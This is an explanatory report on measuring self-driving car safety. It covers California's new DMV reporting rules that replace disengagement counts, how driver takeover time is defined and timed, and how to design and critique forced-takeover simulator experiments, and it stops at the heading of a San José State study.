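| Hard braking | Each event above the thresholds given below | Companies testing with or without a driver, monthly |
| Miles travelled | Miles in automated mode | Companies that test, monthly; companies with deployed vehicles, quarterly |

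A braking event is reportable only on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 miles per hour) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. Braking at just over 5 metres per second squared for half a second slows the car by only about 2.5 metres per second, so a reportable event requires longer or harder braking.

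The DMV's reason for the change is that disengagements often happen "for discretionary or routine operational reasons", especially when a test driver is on board. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* credits this argument to industry comments. The DMV concluded that system failures and immobilisations would give a more accurate picture of safety because they leave out the routine cases.

The DMV had first planned to expand disengagement reporting, according to an April 2025 proposal in California DMV's *Express Terms*, which compiles the successive drafts of the rules. Companies would have filed monthly reports with coordinates, a cause from a fixed list and the software version. They would have reported any deactivation that the test driver thought appropriate, regardless of what a simulation later predicted, and left out only planned tests and arrivals at the geographic edge of the operational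 design domain. The industry collectively opposed the expansion, and the DMV dropped it. The DMV removed the software version from the routine reports but kept the rule against filtering events by simulation, which now applies to system failures.

Under the new measures, collision reports were due in the new format immediately, monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). In early December, no data from any of these reports appeared to be public. The record may also have a permanent gap, because the last annual disengagement reports stop at 30 November 2025, nine months before monthly reporting began.

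The rules may change again. The law firm Covington notes that the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action and that state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the rules.

### Whether the new measures are less open to discretion

When data appear, someone will divide miles by system failures, and the result will look much better than the old figure. Suppose that 40 of Nuro's 244 disengagements in 2025 were system failures (the 40 is invented). Its figure would rise from 646 miles to about 3,900 with no change in how its cars drove. A chart that joins the old series to the new one would therefore show false progress.

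The definition also leaves room for judgement. In *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency told the DMV that it did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but it found the new term "perhaps even more problematic" because it "appears to be entirely subjective".

The new rule does not clearly cover bad decisions by working software. For example, a car with no faults might start to pull out in front of a cyclist, forcing the test driver to brake. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safe operation required the driver to act. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether the bad decision was a "malfunction". The definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", which might cover this case, but a company could argue that the software performed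 as designed. The takeover would then go unrecorded, even though a takeover rate should include it.

SFMTA hoped that the California DMV's reporting forms would make reporting less subjective. The DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* gives companies nine cause codes, including software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. Fixed codes are easier to analyse than the hundreds of free-text descriptions in the old reports. However, a company chooses a code only after it has decided that the event was a system failure, so the codes don't help with that decision.

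Hard braking is a more objective measure, since a computer can apply the thresholds without human judgment. But the DMV would count it only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. SFMTA pointed out that almost no streets in San Francisco apart from freeways have limits that high, so companies would probably report no braking events in the city, where most of California's automated driving has taken place. It added that cars can kill pedestrians at lower speeds, and asked the DMV to include any braking for a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. SFMTA also acknowledged that hard braking may show either an excellent response or a failure to anticipate, so a low count isn't automatically good.

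Immobilisations matter most for vehicles without a driver, and their definition has gaps too. SFMTA objected to the phrase "in an active travel lane" because a company might decide that the space in front of a fire station is not one. It also warned that a car waiting 20 minutes for remote help might not count as unable to continue.

The new rules cover deployed vehicles, which is a clear improvement, but they could still miss some dangerous behaviour. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the DMV barred Waymo's vehicles from state freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the reason was that robotaxis had driven through construction zones. A driverless car that enters a closed lane and keeps going is not immobilised,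 and companies don't have to report hard braking in commercial service, so the incident may not appear in the routine reports unless the car hits something or a police officer issues a notice.

### The case for keeping disengagement reports

In *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025), San Francisco's county transport planners asked the DMV to keep disengagement rates and improve them. They wanted rates of disengagements, collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations for both testing and deployment, with miles broken down by place, type of road and time of day, because all these rates vary with driving conditions. That breakdown would answer the objection about easy and hard roads. The final rules separate miles by type of permit but not by road or city, although companies must give the coordinates of each failure during testing to four decimal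 places, or about 11 metres. Outsiders with access to the reports could map the failures but would have no mileage for each area to divide them by.

The strongest argument for the old figure is that it was public. A campaign group, a city or a passenger could read in the annual reports that a company's test drivers were taking over every 646 miles, and ask why. SFCTA wanted the DMV to publish everything it receives under the new rules, and SFMTA worried about a shift away from open data. The California Legislature had also cited transparency in Assembly Bill 3061, which would have extended disengagement reports to deployed vehicles. According to SFCTA, the bill was vetoed because of its timetable.

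The old figure was also useful for following one company over time if the change was large. Zoox had a disengagement every 1,627 miles in 2020, according to The Robot Report, and one every 60,682 miles in 2025. Its disengagements fell from about 63 to 20 while it drove twelve times as far. Easier roads or a narrower reading of the rule could explain a doubling in miles per disengagement, but they would have to differ extremely to explain a 37-fold rise, so Zoox's system very probably improved a great deal.

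Smaller changes, or none, are harder to interpret. Nuro had one disengagement every 2,022 miles in 2019, according to *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, and one every 2,044 miles in 2024. Five years of development must have changed the system, so routes, vehicles or counting must have changed as well. Waymo's figure rose from about 11,000 miles in the reports released in early 2019 to 19,234 in 2025, but by then much of its driving had moved into commercial service and was no longer counted.

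The industry is right that disengagements include many routine events, but that is a better reason to classify the events than to stop collecting them. The April 2025 draft would have put failures and safety-critical takeovers in one category and takeovers at the driver's discretion in another, so that anyone could calculate a rate for each. A sudden drop in the discretionary category might have revealed that a company had told its drivers to wait longer. Companies would have had to review and code every takeover, and the DMV would also have had more work.

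### Supervised consumer cars

California's disengagement reports never covered Level 2 systems such as Tesla's. Published intervention figures for these cars come from the manufacturer, volunteers who log their own drives, or independent testers. The same five questions apply to all three, but the problems they reveal differ by source.

A manufacturer can collect records from every car, so its figure may be based on a very large number of miles. But these records rarely show why an owner took over. If the company publishes only "critical" interventions, readers need to know the rule used to select them and the number of takeovers before and after applying it.

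Manufacturers may prefer to publish miles per crash, which measures the car and its driver together. If a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and owners catch 99 out of 100, the cars will crash once every 100,000 miles. That figure is a poor measure of how the system would drive alone, and it would get worse if owners became less attentive, even with the same software.

Volunteer logs can also be biased by who takes part. Enthusiasts may forgive small mistakes, while other owners may start logging only after a frightening drive, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. A few people can also dominate the total, as they did in the openpilot recordings. Logs that record every drive automatically are more trustworthy than logs whose owners choose afterwards which drives to enter. Volunteers can usually note the software version, which California's reports lacked, but the first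 figures for a new version come from few miles, driven by the owners keenest to install it.

Owners also learn to switch the automation off where it fails. If a car mishandles one junction on a 20-mile commute, its owner may have to intervene there every morning in the first week. By the second week, the owner switches the automation off before the junction and back on after it. The log then contains no critical interventions, although the software hasn't changed. A figure should therefore include the places where owners chose not to use the system, or at least the share of each trip they drove themselves.

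Independent testers can avoid much of this by giving trained drivers a fixed route and fixed instructions, but their results still depend on the route. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Seeks Accountability, Transparency on ADAS-Related Crashes* (2021) cites a 2020 AAA study that found a system anomaly every eight miles over 4,000 miles of driving. AAA's 2025 study found a notable event every 3.2 miles. The 2025 rate is two and a half times as high, but that doesn't show that driver assistance got worse, because AAA looked for heavy traffic in 2025 and a "notable event" may not mean the same thing as an "anomaly".

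Independent tests are also short. At one anomaly every eight miles, a 4,000-mile test yields about 500 anomalies, enough for a reliable rate. But if a takeover were necessary only once every 5,000 miles, the same test would have about a 45% chance of recording none.

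## Timing the driver's response

Takeover time is the interval between a start point and an end point, and researchers define both differently. A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads. The forward radar fails, and a second and a half later a stationary lorry comes into view around a bend. After another second and a half, the system detects its fault and sounds an alert, seven seconds before the car would hit the lorry. The driver looks up, takes the wheel, presses the button for manual driving and steers into the next lane while braking.

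| Stage | Seconds after the failure | Seconds after the lorry is visible | Seconds after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry comes into view | 1.5 | 0 | – |
| Alert sounds | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Eyes reach the road | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Hands reach the wheel | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Driver presses the button | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Steering wheel first moves | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Steering passes 2 degrees | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
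| Brake pedal passes 10% of its travel | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Car is clear of the lorry's lane | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Steering and speed are steady | 15.0 | 13.5 | 12.0 |

A researcher could publish this driver's reaction time as 0.7, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 or 2.8 seconds, or as 5.8 seconds if timing starts at the failure. The takeover time is 2.8 seconds if the first deliberate input is the one that takes the steering past 2 degrees.

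Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, reported two such numbers. They measured "reaction time" up to the first steering movement or brake press, and "takeover time" up to a 2-degree change in steering angle. They told participants to brake first, which switched off the automation, and then to steer around a construction zone. A participant who braked after 1.5 seconds and steered after 3 seconds would have a "takeover time" of 3 seconds, even though they had started slowing the car 1.5 seconds earlier.

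### Starting the clock

When there is an alert, timing normally starts with it. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization also known as ISO 21959, treats the time stamp of the takeover request as the start of the driver's transition. The time stamp should mark when the sound or light reached the driver, which may be slightly later than when the software triggered it.

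If a hazard is visible before the alert, the alert is an unreliable starting point for timing, because the driver may be responding to the hazard. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 publications from their meta-analysis because the alert and the critical event did not occur at the same time. They cite an experiment in which the obstacle was visible three seconds before the alert, so drivers could take over before timing began. In the invented event, the driver was reading and probably responded to the alert, but eye-tracking data showing a glance at the road in the preceding 1.5 seconds would cast doubt on that. Researchers can avoid the problem by making the hazard appear at the same time as the alert.

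For a failure that the driver can feel, such as a burst tyre, ISO allows the clock to start at the first perceptible sign.

### When nothing announces the failure

Suppose the same radar fails in a Level 2 car, and the system never detects the fault. The driver is watching the road and sees the lorry 1.5 seconds after the failure, but expects the car to brake for it. The car would normally start to slow at 4 seconds. The driver realises at 5.5 seconds that it isn't slowing, and brakes at 6.5 seconds.

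The response took 6.5 seconds from the failure, 5 seconds from the lorry's appearance and 2.5 seconds from the moment the car should have started braking. The last of these has two parts:

- Response time after a silent failure = time to notice the failure + time to respond once it is noticed

Here the first part takes 1.5 seconds and the second takes 1 second. Timing from an alert leaves out nearly all of the first part, because the driver only has to notice the alert. A takeover time of 2.8 seconds after a chime is therefore not evidence that the same driver would respond as quickly to a silent failure, which a driver who is looking away might not notice until the collision.

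Before the test, the researcher has to define the critical event from which reaction time is measured. It is often better to start timing when an attentive driver could first have seen or felt that something was wrong than when the failure occurs, because a steering fault on a straight road may have no visible effect until the next bend. If the researcher also logs the time of the failure, others can recalculate the reaction time.

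The starting point for timing a response can be hard to identify when a hazard grows gradually. Wang and Zhou cite research on rear-end conflicts in which the start of braking was better described by how quickly the vehicle ahead loomed in the driver's view than by a fixed reaction time. Their own braking model has a 0.34-second delay, but they warn against reading it as a reaction time because it includes vehicle and signal-processing delays. Many of the takeovers they studied had no takeover request from which to time the response, so those drivers' response times can't be determined from the logs.

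### Stopping the clock

ISO 21959:2020 defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, according to a review by Liang and colleagues. They found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some take it to mean that the driver is physically ready, with hands on the wheel or a finger on the manual-driving button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, take it to mean the first conscious steering or braking input. For the invented driver, the first interpretation gives a takeover time of 1.5 or 1.9 seconds, and the second gives 2.8 seconds.

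The wording of the ISO report rules out some of these answers but not all. In its model, the driver's preparation ends with a "significant driver intervention". Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, interpret this as a clear request to switch off the automation, by pressing a button or by steering or braking beyond a threshold, so resting hands on the wheel doesn't qualify. BSI (2023), the British standards body, gives a similar definition and lists the accelerator as well as deactivation switches among the usual interventions. Both 1.9 and 2.8 seconds could therefore pass as ISO takeover times. The ISO report is also informative, which means that it sets no requirements, so readers can't tell which driver action ended the measurement just from a claim that a study follows ISO 21959.

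The term "take-over time" needs more careful reading in older papers. Maggi and colleagues point out that an influential 2013 study used it for the time between the request and the critical event, now usually called the time budget. In a paper that follows this usage, a "take-over time" of seven seconds may be how long the driver had to respond rather than how long the driver took.

The first deliberate input is the better endpoint for judging safety, because neither a hand on the wheel nor a button press moves the car out of danger. The endpoints also seem to reflect different abilities. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) recorded the first look at the road, the button press and the first deliberate input in 466 simulator takeovers. They then tried to predict each time from driver characteristics,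 measures of the driver's awareness of the surroundings, and measures of spare capacity (the driver's ability less the demands of the task). The awareness measures improved the predictions of all three times. The spare capacity measures reduced the error for the first deliberate input by about 12%, but made no significant difference for the look or the button press. A quick button press is therefore weak evidence that the driver has quickly decided what to do.

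The button press is still worth logging because it is unambiguous, and because in some vehicles steering has no effect until the driver presses the button.

### Thresholds and accidental inputs

Researchers usually identify the first conscious input by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal position above 10%, according to Liang and colleagues' review. These thresholds exclude small movements, such as the wheel shifting when the driver grips it, but they also add a delay that depends on how quickly the driver steers or brakes. A driver who turns the wheel at 10 degrees per second passes 2 degrees after 0.2 seconds, while one who turns it at 2 degrees per second takes 1 second. The second driver's recorded reaction time is therefore 0.8 seconds longer, even if both started at the same moment. An analyst can correct for this by using the threshold to confirm that the input was deliberate,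 then tracing the log back to where it began.

Similar-looking thresholds can measure different things. Wang and Zhou count steering when the car detects the driver's force on the wheel and the wheel is turning faster than 2 degrees per second, a threshold for speed rather than angle. They exclude the accelerator when they time the first input, but *Steering through Time* (2026) includes it, so a driver who responds to an alert by speeding up has a takeover time only in the latter study.

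If the automation is still steering when the alert sounds, it can turn the wheel past 2 degrees in a bend before the driver touches the wheel. The analyst then needs to know the force the driver applies, or the difference between the actual steering angle and the angle the automation commanded. Pedal data can also contain false positives, because a foot returning from the floor can brush the brake. Requiring the input to last for a fixed period, such as a quarter of a second, removes most of these, and the analyst can use video to resolve the rest.

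### Eyes and hands

Eye trackers record where a driver is looking, but the moment when the eyes count as having reached the road depends on the software's settings. In the 2025 simulator study, Liang and colleagues used a headset that recorded the position of the eyes every 5 milliseconds but the scene in front of the driver only about every 33. The software treated the gaze as resting on something when it moved slower than 900 pixels per second, and a different limit would change the result. Looking at the road also doesn't prove that the driver has understood the scene.

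The equipment can affect who takes part. The study accepted only people who could drive without glasses, which would tend to exclude older drivers.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) describes two common sensors for detecting hands on the steering wheel. One measures the twisting force on the steering column and can miss hands that rest on the wheel without turning it. The other detects touch electrically, but the touch may be from a single finger. Video shows more, but someone has to decide in which frame the hand reached the wheel. Two people should code the same clips separately, without knowing which alert the driver received, and the study should report how much their answers differed.

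Each device also tends to run on its own clock. If the eye tracker is 0.2 seconds behind the simulator, the invented driver's gaze time is wrong by more than a quarter. If every device records the same flash or sound at the start and end of each drive, the analyst can align the clocks and check for drift.

### Medians and upper percentiles

Takeover times are right-skewed, so their mean is usually higher than their median, the time by which half of the drivers have responded. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was on average 1.123 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both.

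That ratio gives a rough idea of the slow drivers when a paper reports only an average. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then:

- Mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)
- 95th percentile ÷ median = e^(1.645σ)

A ratio of 1.123 gives σ = 0.48, so the 95th percentile is about 2.2 times the median, or roughly twice the mean. In an experiment with a mean of 3 seconds, one driver in twenty would then take longer than about 5.9 seconds. This is only an estimate, because real distributions can have longer tails. Wang and Zhou cite a study of non-urgent takeovers in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. That study argued for reporting the whole distribution.

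A measured percentile is better than an estimated one, but small experiments can't measure it reliably. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had about 20 participants. With 20 drivers, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none is slower than the true 95th percentile. It takes 59 drivers to have a 95% chance of including at least one who is. Repeated takeovers by the same people are a poor substitute for more drivers, because a slow driver tends to be slow again and practice changes the times.

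### Drivers who never respond

Leaving out drivers who never respond makes the average response time misleadingly short. In an invented test, ten drivers each have a time budget of 7 seconds. Seven respond, after 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5, 4.4 and 5.6 seconds. Two never respond and hit a lorry at 7 seconds. The tenth driver's recording fails at 2.5 seconds, before any response.

The seven drivers who responded had a mean response time of 3.3 seconds and a median of 3.0, and all responded within the time budget. The mean excludes the two drivers who crashed, so it would have fallen to 2.9 seconds if the driver who took 5.6 seconds had also crashed. Counting each of the two crashes as 7 seconds raises the original mean to 4.1 seconds, but this is a minimum because nobody knows how long those drivers would have taken.

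Survival analysis makes use of the incomplete cases. *survAIval* (2023) describes it as the study of lifespans and what influences them, and here the "lifespan" is the time until the driver responds. A driver whose response the researchers never observed is right-censored, which means that the takeover time is known only to exceed some value. The Kaplan–Meier estimator updates the share of drivers still to respond each time someone does:

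- New share = previous share × (1 − responses at that moment ÷ drivers still under observation just before it)

| Seconds after the alert | Drivers under observation just before | Event | Estimated share still to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 10 | One responds | 90% |
| 2.1 | 9 | One responds | 80% |
| 2.5 | 8 | One recording fails | 80% |
| 2.6 | 7 | One responds | 69% |
| 3.0 | 6 | One responds | 57% |
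| 3.5 | 5 | One responds | 46% |
| 4.4 | 4 | One responds | 34% |
| 5.6 | 3 | One responds | 23% |
| 7.0 | 2 | Two hit the lorry | 23% |

The median is now 3.5 seconds, when the share of drivers who have not yet responded first falls below half, and an estimated 23% do not respond within the time budget. The 90th percentile is known only to be more than 7 seconds, and a paper should report it that way. Two failures among only nine drivers with a known outcome are compatible with a true failure rate between about 3% and 60%. Even if 20 out of 20 drivers respond, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

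The method assumes that drivers who drop out of observation would have responded about as quickly as those who remain. This assumption is reasonable when a recording fails but doubtful when a driver crashes. In this example the crashes cause no difficulty, because both came at the end of the time budget. When crashes happen at different times, as they may if cars drift out of their lanes, treating them as censored gives an estimate of how drivers would have responded had they not crashed. For safety, the more useful figure is the share of all drivers who respond before a crash, with each crash counted as a failure. The same applies if a Level 3 car stops itself after the driver ignores the request, because the driver failed to respond even though nobody was hurt.

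Studies also need a rule for responses before the alert. In the 2025 simulator study, Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of 513 takeovers because participants had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button. Someone who acts early may have been especially alert, while someone who forgets the button has made a mistake that could matter on the road, so a study should report the two counts separately.

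Survival models can also compare groups of drivers, but the meaning of a hazard ratio depends on which event the model counts. Usually the event is the driver's response, so a hazard ratio above 1 means a group responds faster. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) instead treats a response slower than 3.55 seconds as the event, so its hazard ratio of 2.09 for people with two to five years of driving experience indicates a higher risk of a slow takeover.

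### Regaining stable control

In ISO's terms, as Maggi and colleagues explain them, the intervention time is how long the driver needs to carry out the manoeuvre after the first input. The takeover time plus the intervention time is the driving recovery time, and whatever is left of the time budget after that is the remaining action time. The invented driver has a takeover time and an intervention time of 2.8 seconds each, which leaves 1.4 seconds of the seven-second time budget. The 2013 study that Maggi and colleagues discuss used "remaining action time" for the time left after the first input, which would be 4.2 seconds for this driver.

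Stabilisation comes later still. The 2018 edition of ISO's report describes a period after the intervention in which a person may drive worse than usual. It says the start of this period can be hard to identify because the manoeuvre merges into it gradually. Researchers therefore need a sample of each participant's ordinary manual driving for comparison, and a rule for how long steering and speed must stay within the normal range before driving counts as stable.

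In two simulator experiments, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers' steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to stabilise. Warning time averaged six seconds in the studies they reviewed, so many drivers would reach the hazard before they were driving steadily. Heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle.

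They compared measurements from successive periods, starting two seconds apart, and looked for when the differences stopped being statistically significant. An experiment with more participants can detect smaller differences, so it may put stabilisation later. Some of their p-values were close to the usual limit of 0.05. In the second experiment, the speeds in the periods starting at 10 and 12 seconds still differed, with a p-value of 0.048.

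The time is much shorter when measured to the end of a conflict with the vehicle ahead. When a car was closing on that vehicle, Wang and Zhou counted the conflict as resolved once the car had stopped closing, or the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, for at least one second. They used the Kaplan–Meier method because tracking of the vehicle ahead was lost in some recordings. The estimated median was 2.1 seconds after the switch-off, and about a quarter of conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. A driver can therefore end the immediate danger well before steering and speed are steady, so a stabilisation time should be reported with its criterion.

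## Setting up a forced-takeover test

In a forced-takeover test, researchers make the automation hand over control or fail at a planned moment and measure how the driver responds. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found no common protocol. Simpler experiments, which used basic simulators and gave the driver no secondary task, tended to produce shorter takeover times and fewer crashes, so a test's results depend partly on its design.

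### The question and the setting

Most of the later design choices follow from the question the test is meant to answer. A carmaker that wants to know which of two alerts drivers respond to faster can give both to every participant and compare the response times. If it wants to know whether ten seconds is enough for its customers, it needs many more people and should surprise each of them only once, because the answer depends on the slowest few. It helps to write the question with specific numbers, such as "What share of drivers who are watching a video will steer or brake within ten seconds of the alert, at 100 km/h?"

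ISO's guide to designing takeover experiments lists conditions that can change the results, including the driver's knowledge of the system, trust in it, posture and drowsiness. ISO advises researchers to control these conditions or vary them deliberately.

Researchers usually run forced-takeover tests in a simulator because they can stage the same crash for every participant without hurting anyone. But participants know they are safe, and some feel sick. In a simulator that doesn't move, they also can't feel the car brake or pull to one side, so these simulators are poorly suited to testing failures that drivers would notice by feel.

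On a test track, participants drive a real car and feel real forces, and researchers can use a soft dummy vehicle as the obstacle. Speeds have to be lower, though, and a driver on an empty track with a researcher watching is likely to suspect something will happen.

Researchers can also run the test on an ordinary road as a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden driver makes the car appear automated. The participant sits at the wheel while a trained driver behind a screen controls the car with a second wheel and set of pedals. Participants experience real traffic and real boredom, but researchers can't responsibly stage a near-crash in traffic, so this setting suits calm takeover requests, such as one at the end of a motorway. The study also involves deceiving participants, so an ethics committee has to approve it and the researchers have to explain the deception afterwards.

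### The participants

Many of the studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. This is a problem when estimating how many customers will respond in time, because students on a campus may be younger and more used to screens than the people who buy the car. It does little harm when comparing two alerts that every participant tries.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that the test has to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between the average times of two groups, at the usual 5% significance level:

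- Participants per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

In the experiments Liang and colleagues tabulate in their review, the standard deviation of takeover time is usually around one second. Detecting a half-second difference between two groups would therefore take about 63 people per group. If each person experiences both conditions, and their two times have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 people in total are enough.

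Estimating slow responses takes more people. A test with the minimum of 59 participants supports a claim about 95% of drivers only if every participant responds in time. If one responds late, the test needs 93 participants. A claim about 99% of drivers needs 299 participants, all of whom must respond in time.

### Instructions, practice and the automated drive

The instructions partly determine what the test measures. Asking participants to "take over as quickly as you can" measures how fast they are able to respond. If they hear only what the owner's manual says, their behavior will be closer to that of customers. The instructions also have to match the automation level, so experimenters testing a Level 2 system should tell participants that they must watch the road.

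Nearly all the studies in Soares and colleagues' review included a practice drive, usually with some switching between manual and automated driving. Without practice, a slow response might mean only that the participant couldn't find the button. But rehearsing the takeover itself removes much of the surprise. One compromise is to let participants practice switching the automation on and off without a takeover request or a hazard.

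The automated drive before the alert should be long enough for the participant to get used to not driving. If the alert comes after a minute, the participant has hardly had time to get bored or drowsy. The researchers should also randomize the timing of the alert so that participants can't predict it.

The secondary task can be artificial or natural. An artificial memory task puts a similar load on all participants and produces a score that shows whether they were doing it. A video or a game is closer to what people will do in their own cars, and games were the most common task in the studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed. The task's position also matters, because a film on the dashboard keeps the driver's eyes near the road and leaves the hands free, whereas a phone does neither.

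### The failure, the time budget and the alert

The simulated failure should be one the real system could have, and the simulated car should behave as the real one would after the alert. According to ISO, a Level 2 system may stop driving immediately after it asks the driver to take over. A test that simulates this is much harsher than a Level 3 takeover, and its results don't apply to Level 3 systems.

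How the driver takes control can also limit what the test shows. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), participants in a simulator approached a work zone and took control by pressing the brake pedal. Such a test can't show how many drivers would have steered first.

Traffic has to be the same for every driver, because a driver who needs to change lanes must first find a gap. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers without a secondary task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Speed also matters. *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk* (2025), another simulator study, links higher speed, more traffic and watching videos to a greater risk of crashing, and a longer time budget to a lower risk.

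A test of a particular car should use the time budget that the car gives. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites ten seconds for Mercedes-Benz. A seven-second test can't simply replace a ten-second one, because drivers tend to respond more slowly when they have more time. A test meant to find the point at which drivers start to fail needs several time budgets, such as the 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds used in the work-zone study.

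The time budget also determines how far away the hazard is when the alert sounds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 metres in seven seconds and 278 metres in ten. On a straight, clear road a driver could see a stationary lorry from further away than that, so something has to hide it until the alert, such as a bend or a large vehicle ahead.

Which alert to use is a question in itself, but in any test the researchers should measure its loudness at the driver's ear.

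### One takeover or several

Repeated takeovers provide more data from each person, but people get better with practice. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites an experiment in which repetition shortened the time drivers took to look at the road and to put their hands on the wheel. The usual remedy is a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition comes first, second, third and so on equally often. This keeps comparisons fair by spreading the effect of practice evenly over the conditions, but the average time is still that of people who have practised.

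Varying the hazards makes it harder for participants to learn a single manoeuvre. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020), each participant faced eight events, including cyclists, a swerving vehicle and sensor errors in curves. Half the participants faced them in one order and half in the opposite order. Every event therefore had the same average position, but the cyclists always came first or last and the swerving vehicle always fourth or fifth. If people learn most from their first takeover, the cyclists would look harder to handle than they are.

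A test can also combine the two approaches by treating each person's first takeover as the main result and analysing the later ones separately.

### What to record

*Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 studies and found that the threshold for a takeover ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036% to 10% of brake pedal travel. Researchers should therefore keep the raw steering, pedal, speed and lane-position signals so that others can apply a different threshold.

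Only seven of those 71 papers counted collisions, but any test meant to support a safety claim should report them. Researchers should also write down their thresholds and their reasons for excluding data before they test anyone. Otherwise they could choose, even unintentionally, the rules that give the best result.

### Signs of a faulty design

Most of the common faults leave signs in the data:

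| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Participants expect the event | They look up or pause the secondary task before the alert |
| Practice | Times fall from the first takeover to the last, whatever the condition |
| The hazard is visible before the alert | Some drivers respond before the alert or implausibly soon after it |
| No manual-driving baseline | The results look normal, but a swerve could be due to the takeover or to the simulator's steering |
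| Too few participants | The 95th percentile changes a great deal when the analyst removes one driver |

Two simulator studies, one at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands and one at San José State University in California, used nearly opposite approaches to repetition and baselines.

### The TU Delft experiment

For *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) aimed for 40 participants and ended up with 57 (33 men and 24 women, aged 18 to 72). Each received a 20-euro voucher. After a ten-minute practice drive that included the takeover process, each participant had nine takeovers.

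Before every takeover, the simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a straight two-lane motorway while the participant did a memory task. A blue box kept changing position on a screen, and the participant had to press a button when it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. An easier version required no recall. After 30 to 60 seconds, when the car was seven seconds away from an earlier crash that blocked its lane, three beeps sounded and the words "Please Take Over!" appeared at the top left of the windscreen. The participant had to take control at once, pass the crash in the left lane, move back and return control to the automation.

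The nine takeovers combined three versions of the memory task with three traffic levels (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre). After exclusions, Liang and colleagues analysed 466 takeovers.

Liang and colleagues report that no drivers crashed. In heavier traffic, drivers came closer to a collision, braked harder and turned the wheel further. They also felt less satisfied, more at risk and more pressed for time. A harder memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel less satisfied and more at risk, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or how far they turned the wheel.

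The design is well suited to these comparisons because every participant experienced every combination. It is much weaker evidence of how a surprised owner would respond, because the participants knew that an alert would come within a minute, that there would be a crash ahead and that they should move left. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that learning may have affected the results despite the practice drive, the varied order and the random timing. The crash may also have been visible before the alert, since the road was straight. A few participants did take over early, though they may have been anticipating the alert.

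None of the 57 drivers crashed, but that result is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 5% of drivers, even under these favourable conditions.

Liang and colleagues also asked how much time drivers would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds, and the slower ones wanted the most:

- Preferred time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × median takeover time (all in seconds)

By this formula, drivers who take three seconds to respond would like about 8.7 seconds. Liang and colleagues also found that drivers did best when they had five to six seconds left after their first input. They call this remaining time the takeover buffer and would set a time budget by adding it to the predicted takeover time.

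The experiment can't show that a longer buffer causes a better takeover. The time budget was always seven seconds, so the only drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had responded within two. They may have done better because they were skilled or alert, and might have done just as well with less time. The statistical tests also treat the takeovers as independent, although nine of them could come from one quick driver. Researchers would have to assign different time budgets at random to separate the effect of the buffer from that of the driver.

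The proposed rule is also flawed because it can give a slower driver less time than a faster one. It adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would therefore get 9.35 seconds in total, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40.

### The San José State study

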